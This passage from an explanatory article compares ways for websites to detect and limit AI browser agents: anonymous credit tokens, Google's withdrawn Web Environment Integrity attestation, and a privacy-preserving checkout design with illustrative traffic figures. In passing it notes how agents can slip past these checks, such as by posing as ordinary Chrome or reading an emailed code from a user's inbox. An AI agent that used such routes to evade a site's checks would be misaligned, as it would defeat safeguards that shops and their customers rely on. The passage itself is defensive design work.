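The site can't tell whether 20 different tags came from one user or 20. A second design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, gives the agent a balance to spend on requests. The site learns how much the agent spends each time but not how much remains, and it can return credit to well-behaved agents.

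These designs address a weakness of signed cloud agents, which is that thousands of users share one identity. When one user's agent exceeds its limit, the site can refuse that agent's extra requests and still serve the others. A hashed user ID also allows this, but it lets the site link all of that user's visits.

The limit works only as well as the first check, because someone with 1,000 accounts could get 1,000 credentials. In both designs, whoever checks a credential also needs the issuer's secret key, so a shop would have to issue its own credentials or rely on a large intermediary. An agent can also bypass the system by looking like ordinary Chrome.

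### Device attestation and Web Environment Integrity

In 2023, Google engineers proposed a broader check called Web Environment Integrity. A page would request proof of the browser's environment, and the browser would pass the request to an attester, such as Google Play on an Android phone. The attester would sign a statement about the device and the application, tied to that request so nobody could reuse it elsewhere. The site's operator would then decide whether to trust the attester and the result.

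The main objection was that sites could start refusing any browser without an accepted statement. Device makers and operating-system companies would then effectively decide which browsers people could use. A new browser, an unusual Linux system or a phone with modified software might not work on banking and shopping sites, even if its user had done nothing wrong. Mozilla opposed the proposal, and the makers of Brave and Vivaldi criticised it publicly.

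Google's engineers anticipated part of this problem and suggested that browsers could withhold the statement from a small share of genuine visits, so that a site couldn't require it without losing customers. If a strict site had 100,000 genuine visits a day and browsers withheld the statement on 5% of them, the site would turn away 5,000 visits a day. But this safeguard makes attestation less useful for decisions about individual visits, since an attacker could claim to be in the 5%. It would also have depended on companies with market power keeping it after sites began asking them to remove it.

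Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 after this opposition and turned to a narrower version for media players embedded in Android apps. The objection applies to Apple's tokens too, because Apple decides which devices qualify. The tokens do less harm if sites give people without a qualifying device another way to get access.

Attestation would have another drawback for AI agents. A genuine attestation that Chrome was running on a real laptop wouldn't show that Claude for Chrome was clicking the buttons. To detect that, the attester would have to monitor extensions or report when an agent was active. Google and Apple could then influence whether sites accepted their competitors' agents.

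### A checkout that keeps no identifier

Consider a shop that wants to protect payments and doesn't object to agents as such. Visitors can browse without any detection script, although the shop slows down extremely fast traffic. The checks start when a visitor presses the payment button:

1. If the request carries a signature, the shop verifies it. An accepted agent goes ahead within the shop's limits for that product, but an invalid signature counts as a contradiction.
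2. For unsigned visitors, a short script checks whether the browser engine fits the claimed name and whether the automation flag is on. The shop also compares the handshake with the name.
3. If the engine contradicts the name or the flag is on, the user has to approve the order with a passkey or in their bank's app. The shop doesn't block anyone at this step.
4. If only the handshake looks wrong, or the script couldn't run, the result is uncertain, because company firewalls and privacy tools can cause both. These visitors can choose between a passkey, a code sent to them and a phone call.
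5. The shop deletes the attributes as soon as it has a result. It keeps the result with the order for seven days, in case a customer complains, and sends nothing to other sites.

The shop still has the customer's name and address for the delivery, and it needs a temporary session to hold the basket. But it creates no device identifier that it could use to recognise the customer next month. The legal case is stronger than for a script on every page, because the check protects a payment the customer has just requested.

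Suppose the shop has 10,000 checkouts a day, 200 of them by agents. Contradictions appear for 70% of unsigned cloud agents and 1% of people. About 5% of those agents and 3% of people get an uncertain result.

| Visitor | Checkouts | Go ahead | Must approve the order | Choose a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agents | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsigned cloud agents | 60 | 15 | 42 | 3 |
| Local agents | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
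| People | 9,800 | 9,402 | 98 | 300 |

Only 42 of the 140 visitors who must approve their orders are agents. If the shop blocked all 140, it would lose 98 genuine customers a day. An approval step delays most of those customers by perhaps half a minute.

The design misses 15 cloud agents whose browsers show no contradiction and all 100 local agents, such as Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Comet. The shop would also miss any agent that fills the basket and leaves the payment to its user, and any scraper that only reads prices. A thief using a signed agent would pass the first step, so the shop still needs its normal fraud checks on the card and delivery address.

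These gaps matter less for payments than they appear to from the numbers, because the shop can ask for approval of any unusual order, whether a person or an agent placed it. A passkey or bank app is better than an emailed code, since an agent with access to the user's inbox could read the code. The design would not work for a shop that wanted to ban agents completely. Even if that shop collected far more data about its customers, it could still miss many of the local agents.
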